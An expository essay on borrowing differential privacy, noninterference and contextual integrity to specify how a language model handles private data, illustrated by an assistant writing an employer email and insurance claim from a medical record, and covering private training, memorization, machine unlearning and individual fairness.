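# Borrowing formal privacy definitions to specify how a trained model should behave

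## The three privacy definitions and the idea of specifying a model's behavior

The three privacy definitions come from different fields: differential privacy from the study of statistical databases, noninterference from the security of multi-user computers, and contextual integrity from the ethics of information. A newer question is whether they can also specify how a trained model, especially a language model, should behave. A specification is a statement precise enough that a given behavior either meets it or does not. "Treat personal data with care" is too vague to qualify. "The email reads the same whatever the diagnosis" is much closer, but it still needs a definition of "the same" and an account of what else may vary.

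Suppose Alice has an AI assistant, a language model with access to her files, her mail and her medical record. She will miss six weeks of work for treatment, and she asks the assistant to email her employer about the absence and file a claim with her health insurer. The employer needs the dates, and the insurer needs the diagnosis. The assistant has the same record open for both tasks. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for every input, and each text it writes, such as the email to her employer, is one draw from the distribution for the input it was given.

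### Differential privacy

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, present the definition as a promise from whoever holds a database to each person in it: the use of your data will not affect you, for better or worse, whatever other information is around. To make this exact, let M be a mechanism, meaning a randomized procedure that turns an input into an output, and call two databases x and x′ neighbors if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

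Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from M's own random choices, so the guarantee does not depend on any assumption about the data. With δ = 0, no output may be more than exp(ε) times as likely on one database as on its neighbor. A positive δ loosens this limit, and it has to be tiny because a δ of about one over the number of records would let a mechanism publish a few people's records in full and still satisfy the definition.

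Social scientists used a differentially private procedure long before differential privacy was defined. In randomized response, a survey method for embarrassing or illegal behavior, each participant flips a coin. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she flips again and says "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. Someone who has engaged in the behavior says "Yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities are reversed for "No", so the ratio between them is 3 for either answer, which makes the procedure differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A reader who starts at even odds can be at most 75% sure that a participant who says "Yes" has engaged in the behavior. The survey can still estimate the true share, p, because the expected share of "Yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "Yes", the best estimate of p is 30%.

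The coin flips are necessary because any deterministic procedure that gives different answers on two databases can reveal a row. If we change one database into the other a row at a time, at some step a single row changes the answer, and an adversary who knows all the other rows learns that one. Guarantees also weaken with repeated use because the ε's add up. Two independent answers to the same survey question allow a ratio of 9, and the ε's add up in the same way when a model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Further computation on an output does not weaken the guarantee as long as it does not use the data again.

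NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that large companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed, but says the lack of standards makes it harder to use well. The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a single entry, and Dwork and Roth advise readers to check this whenever someone claims differential privacy.

The point matters especially for Alice, because her email involves no database of many people. The natural adaptation is to call two inputs neighbors when they differ only in the diagnosis in her record. M is then the assistant as it writes the email, and the inequality limits how much the email may differ between the two inputs. At ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, if the word "oncologist" would appear in 30% of the emails for a cancer diagnosis, it must appear in at least 10% of the emails for a broken leg. A sensible assistant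 would use the word in neither. The definition suits the insurance claim less well, because the claim has to state the diagnosis. If it names cancer 99% of the time when Alice has cancer and 1% of the time when she has something else, the ratio is 99, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.6. A much tighter bound would make the claim unreliable. The formula does not distinguish the insurer from the employer, so somebody has to decide separately which outputs it should govern.

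### Noninterference and hyperproperties

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted a requirement for secure systems that anyone could state simply. One group of users does not interfere with another if what it does has no effect on what the other group can see. Formally, let w be any sequence of commands by any users, and let w∖G be the same sequence with every command by group G deleted. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with u if

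out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u) for every w.

In one of their examples, the condition covers all commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If the file did not exist at the start, u will always get the answer that it does not exist, whatever the others have done with it.

Later work often divides a system's inputs into secret and public ones. In Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez's (2013) formulation, the observable output may depend only on the public inputs, so two runs that differ only in their secrets must look identical to the observer. In Alice's case, if the assistant ran twice on records that differ only in the diagnosis, her employer must receive the same email, letter for letter.

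Noninterference is an unusual requirement because it can't be checked by looking at each run on its own. Computer scientists call a requirement that can be checked that way, such as "The email never contains the word oncologist", a trace property, a trace being the record of one run. *Hypercontracts* (2021) argues that noninterference is not a trace property, using an example with one-bit variables. In a short version of the argument, a system has a public input P, a secret input S and an output O. In one run, P = 0, S = 0 and O = 0. In another, P = 0, S = 1 and O = 1. Each run could have come from a harmless system that always gives the same output, whatever the secret is. Someone has to compare the two runs to see that the output changes with the secret.

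*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines the general class. A trace property is a set of traces, or runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of trace properties. A hyperproperty therefore classifies a whole system, represented by the set of all its possible runs, as acceptable or unacceptable. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) puts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness in this class because they all relate several runs to each other.

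Nobody can therefore confirm just by reading Alice's email that it does not depend on her diagnosis. Even a discreet-looking sentence such as "I will be away for six weeks for personal reasons" can reveal it. If the assistant adds "for personal reasons" only when the diagnosis is psychiatric, an employer who has a few such emails can learn what the phrase means. Detecting this requires running the assistant again on a record with a different diagnosis. One bad pair of runs is enough to refute noninterference, as *Hypercontracts* notes, but proving it requires covering every pair.

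Comparing two emails this way works only if the assistant always writes the same email for the same input. Language models usually sample their text, so two runs on an identical record can differ, and the strict requirement then fails even though nothing has leaked. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) describes a looser requirement for systems with free choices, called generalized noninterference. Under this requirement, whatever an observer can see in some run must also be possible under any other value of the secret. This is too loose for a language model. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every text some probability, so every email is possible under every diagnosis. The assistant could write "oncologist" in nine out of ten emails when the diagnosis is cancer, and in one in a million otherwise, and still pass.

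The version that fits a sampling model is probabilistic noninterference. *HyperPCTL* (2018), which introduces a logic for such requirements, illustrates it with a small program in which the chance of each visible result should not depend on the initial value of a secret variable. For inputs x and x′ that differ only in the secret, and for every set S of visible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

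This is the inequality of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, if "neighbors" means inputs that differ only in the secret. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) lists both definitions among the probabilistic hyperproperties. For the email, noninterference requires the distribution of emails to stay the same when the diagnosis changes, while differential privacy limits how much the distribution may change.

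Taken literally, noninterference would also forbid any useful insurance claim, because a claim that names the diagnosis changes when the diagnosis does. Security researchers handle such cases by declassification, an explicit exception that lets some protected information flow. In Finkbeiner and colleagues' formulation, two runs must look alike to an observer until a difference in their public inputs permits a difference in what the observer sees. Declassification adds other conditions that permit a difference, such as the user having logged in. In Alice's case, the exceptions would let the insurer learn the diagnosis and the employer learn the dates. A proof could then show that no other protected information reaches them, but not that these were the right exceptions to make.

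### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is used to choose the exceptions. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory in response to public surveillance, which older accounts of privacy handled badly. It ties privacy to two kinds of norms in particular social contexts: norms of appropriateness, about what is fitting to reveal, and norms of distribution, about where the information may go from there. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

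Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the theory in a form closer to a specification. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and secrecy has no special standing. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. A complete norm has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidence or legal duty). Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient (sender) who shares the patient's (subject) medical data (type) with a doctor (recipient) for a check-up (transmission principle). They add that the analysis is inconclusive if any of the five is missing.

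Alice's case involves three possible flows.

| | Dates to the employer | Diagnosis to the employer | Diagnosis to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice, as employee | Alice, as patient | Alice, as patient |
| Sender | Her assistant, for her | Her assistant, for her | Her assistant, for her |
| Recipient | Employer | Employer | Health insurer |
| Information type | Dates of absence | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
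| Transmission principle | Notice that an employee owes | Without Alice's consent | In confidence, to settle her claim |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

The same sensitive diagnosis appears in two columns, so a rule based only on the type of information could not produce these verdicts. The transmission principle matters as much as the recipient. If Alice had asked the assistant to tell her employer what was wrong, the verdict in the middle column could well be reversed.

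Nissenbaum also gives a reason beyond Alice's own interests for keeping health information from employers. Patients who fear that it will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of medicine and puts others at risk. The same reasoning can go against the patient, as when doctors report a communicable disease to health officials. Her account is far richer than an inequality, which makes it harder to check. Norms can be unwritten, vary between communities, and change. Computer scientists have built logics for expressing them, but somebody must first find the norms and write them down before a behavior can be checked against them.

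### When a permitted fact hints at a forbidden one

The employer may know how long Alice will be away, and the length of an absence is evidence about its cause. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask for leave have cancer, and that 60% of them need six weeks, compared with 2% of everyone else who asks. An employer who knows these figures and reads an email that gives only the dates of a six-week absence should raise their estimate of the probability that Alice has cancer from 5% to about 61%.

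Whether that email violates noninterference depends on what stays fixed when the diagnosis changes. If the dates stay fixed, the assistant can write the same email for every diagnosis. It then satisfies probabilistic noninterference, and differential privacy with ε = 0, but the employer's estimate is still 61%. If the dates change with the diagnosis, as they would in practice, every email with truthful dates fails noninterference, and lowering ε would require blurring or falsifying the dates. The mathematics is sound under either choice of neighbors and gives no reason to prefer one.

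Both formal definitions deliberately exclude some inferences. Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach does not address whether someone can infer unauthorized information from authorized information. Dwork and Roth hold that a survey does not violate privacy by showing that a private attribute correlates with a publicly visible one, because it would have shown the same without any given respondent. Their argument covers what the employer knows about cancer patients in general, but not the fact that Alice will be away for six weeks, which comes directly from her own record.

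Nissenbaum addresses this problem directly by describing a food chain of data, in which analysts derive higher-order data from lower-order data. In her best-known example, the retailer Target worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. She rejects the assumption that anyone entitled to the purchase data is also entitled to know about the pregnancy, and thinks a sound argument may even support tighter limits on the lower-order data because of what it reveals. For Alice, that would favor vaguer dates, but her employer has to arrange cover for six weeks, which is also a legitimate purpose of the workplace. Contextual integrity provides a way to argue about this conflict, but resolving it requires a judgment that no program can derive from the five parameters.

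### Training algorithm, policy and harness

The formal definitions apply to a mechanism, and an AI assistant contains several possible ones. One is the training algorithm, which takes a collection of text and produces the model's weights. A guarantee of differential privacy for this algorithm protects the records in the collection, so an adversary cannot tell whether training used a given record, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* But Alice's medical record need not be in the collection. The assistant reads it later, while working, and a guarantee about training doesn't limit what it then writes to her employer. Brown and colleagues argue that a model should be called privacy-preserving only if it reveals secrets in the right contexts and to the right people, which is a requirement on the policy.

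The policy in turn sits inside a harness, the program that calls the model, feeds it data and carries out its tool calls. If the harness passes on only the dates from Alice's record when it requests the email to her employer, the email can depend on her diagnosis only through those dates. This holds for any policy, including one that would reveal the diagnosis if it were given the full record. The guarantee comes from the harness, so it is lost if the same model runs in a program that passes it the full record. It is also weaker if the harness deletes the line marked "diagnosis" but leaves in the names of the drugs.

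Stating a specification, enforcing it and having evidence that it holds are also easy to confuse. Goguen and Meseguer sharply distinguished a requirement from the system that is supposed to meet it, and they proposed four stages: find out what a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. Differential privacy makes the same separation, since it is, in Dwork and Roth's words, "a definition, not an algorithm".

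For Alice's email, the statement might be that, for any fixed dates, the distribution of emails is the same under every diagnosis. A developer could try to enforce this by training the model on examples of discretion or by having the harness withhold the diagnosis. The evidence could be a proof about the harness's code, or many paired runs with the diagnosis swapped, which can expose a leak but cannot rule one out. In practice, a developer can train a model to be discreet without deciding what would count as a leak, or write down an exact requirement that no known training method is sure to instill.

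Goguen and Meseguer warned that proving a design meets its requirement is worth little until someone also shows that the running code matches the design. For a harness, showing this is laborious but familiar work. A policy has no separate design, only the weights and the rule for sampling from them, so a proof about the policy has to deal with those directly.

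## What private training does and does not say about the trained model

Differential privacy for language models usually applies to the training algorithm. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' letters, and one letter gives Alice's diagnosis. The guarantee limits how much that letter can influence the weights, but it implies much less about what the model will answer when somebody asks about Alice.

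### How private training works

An ordinary training step draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which describes how the weights should change to predict that example better. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in that direction. One unusual example, such as a letter, can have a very large gradient and change the weights in a way that an attacker can detect later.

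Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard private method, changes this step in two ways. It clips each example's gradient separately, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. It then adds random Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to the sum of the gradients. After clipping, one letter can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. An accounting procedure combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a single ε and δ for the finished weights.

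Patterns that many examples share survive the noise because their gradients add up. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google, describes a one-billion-parameter model that was, at its release, the largest open model trained privately from the start. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times C. One sequence could therefore shift the summed gradient by at most 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in a step, while half a million sequences with gradients in the same direction could shift it by far more.

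### A property of the training algorithm

Differential privacy compares what a training algorithm does on two collections of text that differ in one record, such as Alice's letter. It limits how much more probable any set of possible models may be after training on one collection than after training on the other. These probabilities are over all the models that training might have produced, but the hospital ends up with only one. The definition doesn't apply to that one set of weights by itself, just as it doesn't apply to a single "Yes" in the coin-flip survey.

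Differentially private training guarantees little about the model itself, as a short proof shows. Take any fixed model, and let A be the algorithm that ignores its data and always returns that model. The two probabilities are equal for every S, so A is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the best possible values. But the model may answer "lymphoma" when somebody asks about Alice's health, and she may have lymphoma. The definition is working as intended, because the algorithm would have returned the same model if her letter had described a broken leg, so her letter did not cause the disclosure.

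The example is realistic when a developer applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. A model is unlikely to know Alice's diagnosis by chance, but the existing model may have memorized it from a web page, and ε covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not erase such memorized data and that calling the result private can create a false sense of security. An experiment by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, supports this warning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, with and without differential privacy, and found no significant difference in how well the two versions reproduced facts from the original training.

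A model's policy can also be perfectly discreet when its training was not private. A deterministic training algorithm could count the letters that mention lymphoma and store the count in a weight that affects no answer. Removing Alice's letter would change that weight with certainty, so the algorithm fails the definition for every finite ε and every δ below 1. Talking to the model would still not reveal the count, although someone who obtained the weights could read it.

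Together the two cases show that inspecting a finished model cannot establish whether its training was private. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a related result about memorization. They construct pairs of training procedures that release identical models when a certain record is in the data. Without that record, the first procedure would have released the same model and the second a different one. Memorization, in the sense of the difference the record made, is therefore absent in the first procedure and almost total in the second, but querying the released model cannot distinguish them. Checking a claimed ε requires examining the training procedure, by proof or by statistical tests.

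Alice's assistant also reads her record in its prompt, and the training guarantee does not cover the prompt. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several tasks, one of which was to list the names, phone numbers and other personal details in a passage. With private training at ε = 5, the models still did this fairly well, scoring between 0.63 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet they revealed none of the secrets planted in the training data. A private training algorithm can therefore teach a model to copy personal information out of its prompt. Limiting this copying requires a privacy definition that treats the prompt as the protected input.

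### What carries over to the model's answers

The guarantee does have consequences for behavior, because further computation on a private output cannot weaken the bound. Everything the hospital's model writes is computed from its weights, prompts and random choices. If the prompts do not themselves draw on the letters, the inequality that holds for the weights also holds for any conversation with the model, however long or hostile. It also holds for other models built from the first one. In DistilDP, a method that *DP-OPD* (2026) uses for comparison, a developer trains a large model privately, has it write synthetic text, and trains a smaller model on that text by ordinary means, so the guarantee also covers the smaller model.

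The protection no longer holds once developers release anything besides the weights that was computed from the training data. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which applies private training to reinforcement learning, covers only the release of the weights and warns developers to keep the training logs secret.

How well a training guarantee protects a secret depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Let κ be an attacker's best chance of naming it without the model, given everything else they know. Che and colleagues prove that, after training with an (ε, δ) guarantee, no strategy of questioning the model can succeed with probability above

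δ + exp(ε) · κ.

At ε = 2, exp(ε) is about 7.4. If Alice's letter contains a random ten-digit number, the attacker's chance of guessing it stays below one in a billion, given a δ as small as VaultGemma's. If the secret is her diagnosis, and the attacker's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the bound is 37%. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee alone does not rule out a model that makes the attacker seven times as likely to be right. The guarantee therefore protects account numbers much better than it protects facts Alice wants to keep from her employer, such as her diagnosis.

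The attacker's other knowledge includes the rest of the training data. If a colleague's email in the same collection mentions Alice's lymphoma, κ is already high, and the bound on what her own letter adds gives her little protection.

### Records, people and secrets

The hospital's file on Alice probably contains more than one letter. At ε = 1 per record, removing one letter can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, leaving δ aside. If ten letters contain the diagnosis, these factors multiply, so removing all ten can change the probability by a factor of at most e^10, about 22,000. If an attacker would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret, this bound still limits the chance of success to about 2%. For a four-digit code, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of being guessed, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the attacker's chance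 of success.

This multiplication is slightly too pessimistic. For δ = 0, Che and colleagues calculated the largest difference that k copies of a record can make to any score between 0 and 1 a tester might compute from the model. For an even number of copies, it is 1 − exp(−kε/2), while the usual conversion gives tanh(kε/2). At ε = 1, the exact value for two copies is 0.63, compared with 0.76 from the conversion. For ten copies, both are above 0.99, so even the exact value guarantees almost no protection for a secret that appears ten times.

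VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a document, let alone a person. The developers split long documents across sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the standard conversion gives ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. An ε of 14 allows the probability of a training outcome to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. This is an extreme case, because most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

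A developer can choose a larger unit of protection, such as everything that one user contributes. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), which compares 22 privacy mechanisms, describes two ways to do this. The developer can cap the number of records per user and convert the bound as above, or combine each user's records into one update and clip the combined update. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, agree that protection per user would be better wherever text clearly belongs to users, but most web text does not.

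Brown and colleagues had argued in 2022 that even this would not be enough, because private information in text has no clear boundaries. If Alice tells Bob a secret, deleting her messages from the training data leaves Bob's reply, which repeats it. Developers could delete the whole conversation and still miss another in which Bob tells someone else. In another of the paper's examples, an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to colleagues to arrange insurance. A guarantee for each employee would not cover her. Many people can also write about something that is still secret, as when 300 reporters discussed the Panama Papers for a year before publication. Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language models only on text intended for the public.

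Their objection concerns the definition, and better training methods have not removed it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, still presents their proposed unit, the individual secret, as an ideal, and it accepts that protection per user fails when several users write about the same secret. It also notes that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss which unit they protect. To protect each secret as a unit, a developer would need to know which passages in the collection express it, including paraphrases, and could then simply delete those passages instead.

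### What private training has achieved since 2022

Privately trained models have nevertheless done well in tests. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. Every non-private Gemma model they compared reproduced some of its training text. The test detects only near-verbatim copying, so a model that gave Alice's diagnosis in other words would pass.

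Sinha and McKenna informally interpret the guarantee to mean that if a fact occurs in a single training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", whereas it can generally provide facts that occur in many. The claim about single sequences is slightly stronger than ε = 2 supports, since that allows one sequence to change an output's probability by a factor of 7.4, but the copying test gives no reason to doubt it in practice. The model learns that Paris is in France because many sequences contain that fact, and it could learn a rumor about Alice the same way if a hundred people had posted it.

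To test the effect of repetition, Noor and colleagues added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters, with each secret appearing between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each secret and asked the model to continue it. Without differential privacy, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times, and Google's Gemma-2-2B revealed 88%. Some secrets might be easier to learn than others, so the researchers also varied the number of copies of the same 50 secrets in Gemma-2-2B's fine-tuning data. The model revealed none of them after one copy and 90% after ten.

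One of the four models was VaultGemma. When the researchers fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. The guarantee still held for its original training data but had never covered the fine-tuning data.

With private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed a secret in 9,600 attempts over three training runs per model. Of those attempts, 960 involved secrets with 50 copies. The proof does not explain this result, because for 50 copies the conversion gives ε = 250, and a bound of e^250, a number with 109 digits, is too loose to rule out leakage. Results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 were the same, so the formal parameter did not predict the measured leakage within this range. Clipping alone does not explain the result either, since LLaMA with clipping and no noise revealed every secret that appeared 50 times. The attacks were fairly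 simple, with at most ten random completions per secret, and Noor and colleagues note that stronger ones might find more.

A likely reason is that the algorithm adds noise regardless of whether a fact is secret, so it also prevents models from learning rare facts that are not secret. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes, or 900 times in all.

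Models therefore learn less from private training than from ordinary training. VaultGemma correctly answers 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, private fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to 32%, about the same as guessing among three possible answers.

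A model that has not learned a fact may make a false claim instead. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that were correct. On scientific topics, it was 40% for VaultGemma and 50% for Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is about twice the size. They found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The hospital's model could therefore satisfy the strictest guarantee and still tell a caller that Alice has diabetes. The definition does not count this as a failure, because the made-up claim does not depend on her letter.

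Theoretical work suggests that the main drawback of private training is that the model needs more data. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) study an idealized learner that sees sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. They prove that a differentially private algorithm can do this for any countable collection of candidate languages. For some collections of k languages, however, it needs on the order of k/ε examples, while one example would be enough without privacy.

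In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their privately pre-trained model. Other work that year applied differential privacy to later stages of training. *DP-OPD* transfers the abilities of a larger model to one with 82 million parameters at ε = 2, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second paper's privacy guarantee covers one training prompt, which the paper states is not the same as protecting one person. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk on Google's tools for private fine-tuning, Sinha (2026) defines the threat as attacks that extract the fine-tuning data.

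### Machine unlearning

If Alice asks the hospital to delete her letter, European law may entitle her to have the model forget it too. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The safest method is to retrain from scratch without the letter, but this takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, and many researchers judged them by how close the result came to the weights that retraining would have produced.

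Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this standard is mistaken because different data can lead to the same weights. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and two batches with no example in common can have almost the same average. For each batch in its training log that contained Alice's letter, the hospital could search for a batch without the letter that gives nearly the same step. It could then present a training history that never includes the letter but ends at the model's existing weights. An auditor who recomputes every step would accept this history, because the auditor has to allow for the small discrepancies that recomputation on different hardware always produces. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it works for standard models and datasets.

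The existing model would then count as having unlearned the letter even though nobody had changed it. They compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks from several friends. When one friend asks for their bricks back, the builder hands over identical bricks from another friend and leaves the castle standing. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, and that a company can prove at most that it ran a particular one. They draw the parallel with differential privacy themselves. Both depend on what the procedure would have done with other data, which cannot be determined from the weights.

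Forging undermines claims about where a model came from. Whether the model still outputs Alice's diagnosis is a separate question about its policy, which a tester can investigate by prompting the model. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) try to turn differences in behavior before and after unlearning into evidence that a company could offer to the person who requested deletion. The company scores a text by the average drop in its tokens' log-probability from the original model to the new one. They call unlearning auditable if this score separates the deleted texts from the retained ones.

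In a test of eleven unlearning methods for language models, none met all four criteria: forgetting the deleted data, keeping other knowledge, hiding from outsiders which data the company deleted, and being auditable. The last two conflict because a model that reacts unusually to the deleted data gives the company evidence for an audit but also lets outsiders detect that something is missing.

Their solution has two stages. First, where a method leaves too small a difference, further training increases the score directly until each token of the deleted texts is on average about 400 times less probable than before. Then, to produce answers, a sampler takes drafts from the original model, rejects any whose score is too high, and tries again without the words that caused the rejection. On the benchmarks, auditability and resistance to outsiders reached the level of a model retrained from scratch.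 Retention of other knowledge improved for nine of the eleven methods but stayed below that level.

The score shows that two models differ on Alice's letter, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the company computes the score itself and has trained the second model to produce it. The score would also not satisfy Thudi and colleagues, since no step establishes that the letter's influence is gone. The original model, which learned from the letter, still writes the drafts. Alice gets a filter that protects her only as long as nobody runs the original weights without it.

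## Definitions that compare a model's outputs on similar inputs

The bound on Alice's email compares two prompts to one model with fixed weights, whereas a guarantee about training compares two collections of text. The bound is therefore a statement about the policy. Its probabilities come from the random sampling of each token, and how the model got its weights is irrelevant.

Applying the inequality to prompts leaves four choices open:

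- Which inputs are neighbors? Two records may differ only in the line marked "diagnosis", or also in the drugs, the ward and the specialist that go with it.
- Which outputs does the observer see? Alice's employer sees the email and perhaps a calendar entry that goes with it. A company that runs the model on its own servers sees the whole prompt.
- What measures the distance between two output distributions? Suppose the assistant names the diagnosis in 5% of its emails and otherwise always writes the same text. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any set of outputs, is then only 0.05. The ratio in differential privacy is infinite, because an email that names cancer never occurs when Alice has a broken leg.
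- How large may the distance be? In differential privacy, ε and δ set this limit.

### A limit on a causal effect

In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) read the inequality as a limit on how strongly one variable affects another. Scientists measure an effect by intervening, that is, by setting a variable themselves and seeing what changes. If 30% of treated patients recover and 10% of untreated ones do, the treatment has a risk ratio of 3. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a mechanism is differentially private (with δ = 0) exactly when an intervention on one input can never change the probability of an output by more than a factor of exp(ε), whatever population the data come from. At ε = 0 the input has no effect, which is noninterference.

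They wanted to settle a dispute about whether differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's genes depend on Ada's, so his answer is also evidence about her. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's answer to ε without any assumption about the family. Her genes affect the result through both her answer and Byron's, so their effect can be as large as 2ε. Independence matters only for the stronger guarantee of limiting what an observer can learn about Ada.

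Alice's record has the same structure. Her illness determines the diagnosis line, the list of drugs and the length of her absence. If the assistant meets the bound for each entry separately, the illness can still affect the email by up to 3ε. A bound for the diagnosis line alone does not limit the illness's effect through the other two entries.

The same mathematics describes discrimination. In US law, disparate treatment means, roughly, that someone suffered because of a protected attribute such as gender. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) models this by changing the gender entry in a system's input and comparing the probabilities of a bad outcome. The paper changes the entry rather than the attribute itself because a person of a different race, for instance, would probably also have a different address and job. Privacy and discrimination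 still differ in why the dependence is objectionable. An employer who doesn't know how the assistant's wording depends on the diagnosis learns nothing about the diagnosis from it, but an applicant rejected for her gender suffers even if nobody notices the pattern.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already carried the idea from privacy to decisions about people. Let M assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as getting a loan or not, and let d(x, y) say how different two people are for the purpose of that decision. M is fair if, for all x and y,

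D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between distributions. With total variation as D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of a loan by at most ten percentage points. Differential privacy with δ = 0 is a special case, in which x and y are databases, D is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and d is ε times the number of records that differ. The general condition replaces the all-or-nothing notion of a neighbor with a matter of degree.

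Dwork and colleagues wanted a better definition of fairness than statistical parity, which requires that a group get each outcome as often as the whole population does. A firm can satisfy parity, for example, by choosing the right number of minority candidates but deliberately picking unqualified ones, then cite their poor results to justify discrimination later. Individual fairness would require the firm to give a strong minority candidate nearly the same chance as any similar candidate.

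A lender that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan also satisfies the condition, as does an assistant that answers every request with the same sentence. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function based on the lender's goals and use linear programming to find the rule with the lowest expected loss that meets the condition.

Dwork and colleagues call obtaining a justified metric d one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and expect a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organization to propose one. The mathematics works equally well with a bad metric. In one of their examples, a metric based on something like credit scores splits customers into two distant clusters. Nine tenths of a minority fall into the low-score cluster and make up half of it. A hostile lender can send that whole cluster an insulting advertisement, which drives away most of the minority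 and few other people, while still treating similar customers alike.

Later work did not remove this difficulty. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that a method that only samples the metric cannot guarantee fairness for every pair of people, so it uses a weaker notion of fairness that can be proved. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) still calls what "similar" means the obvious question and mentions a proposal to include a human arbiter.

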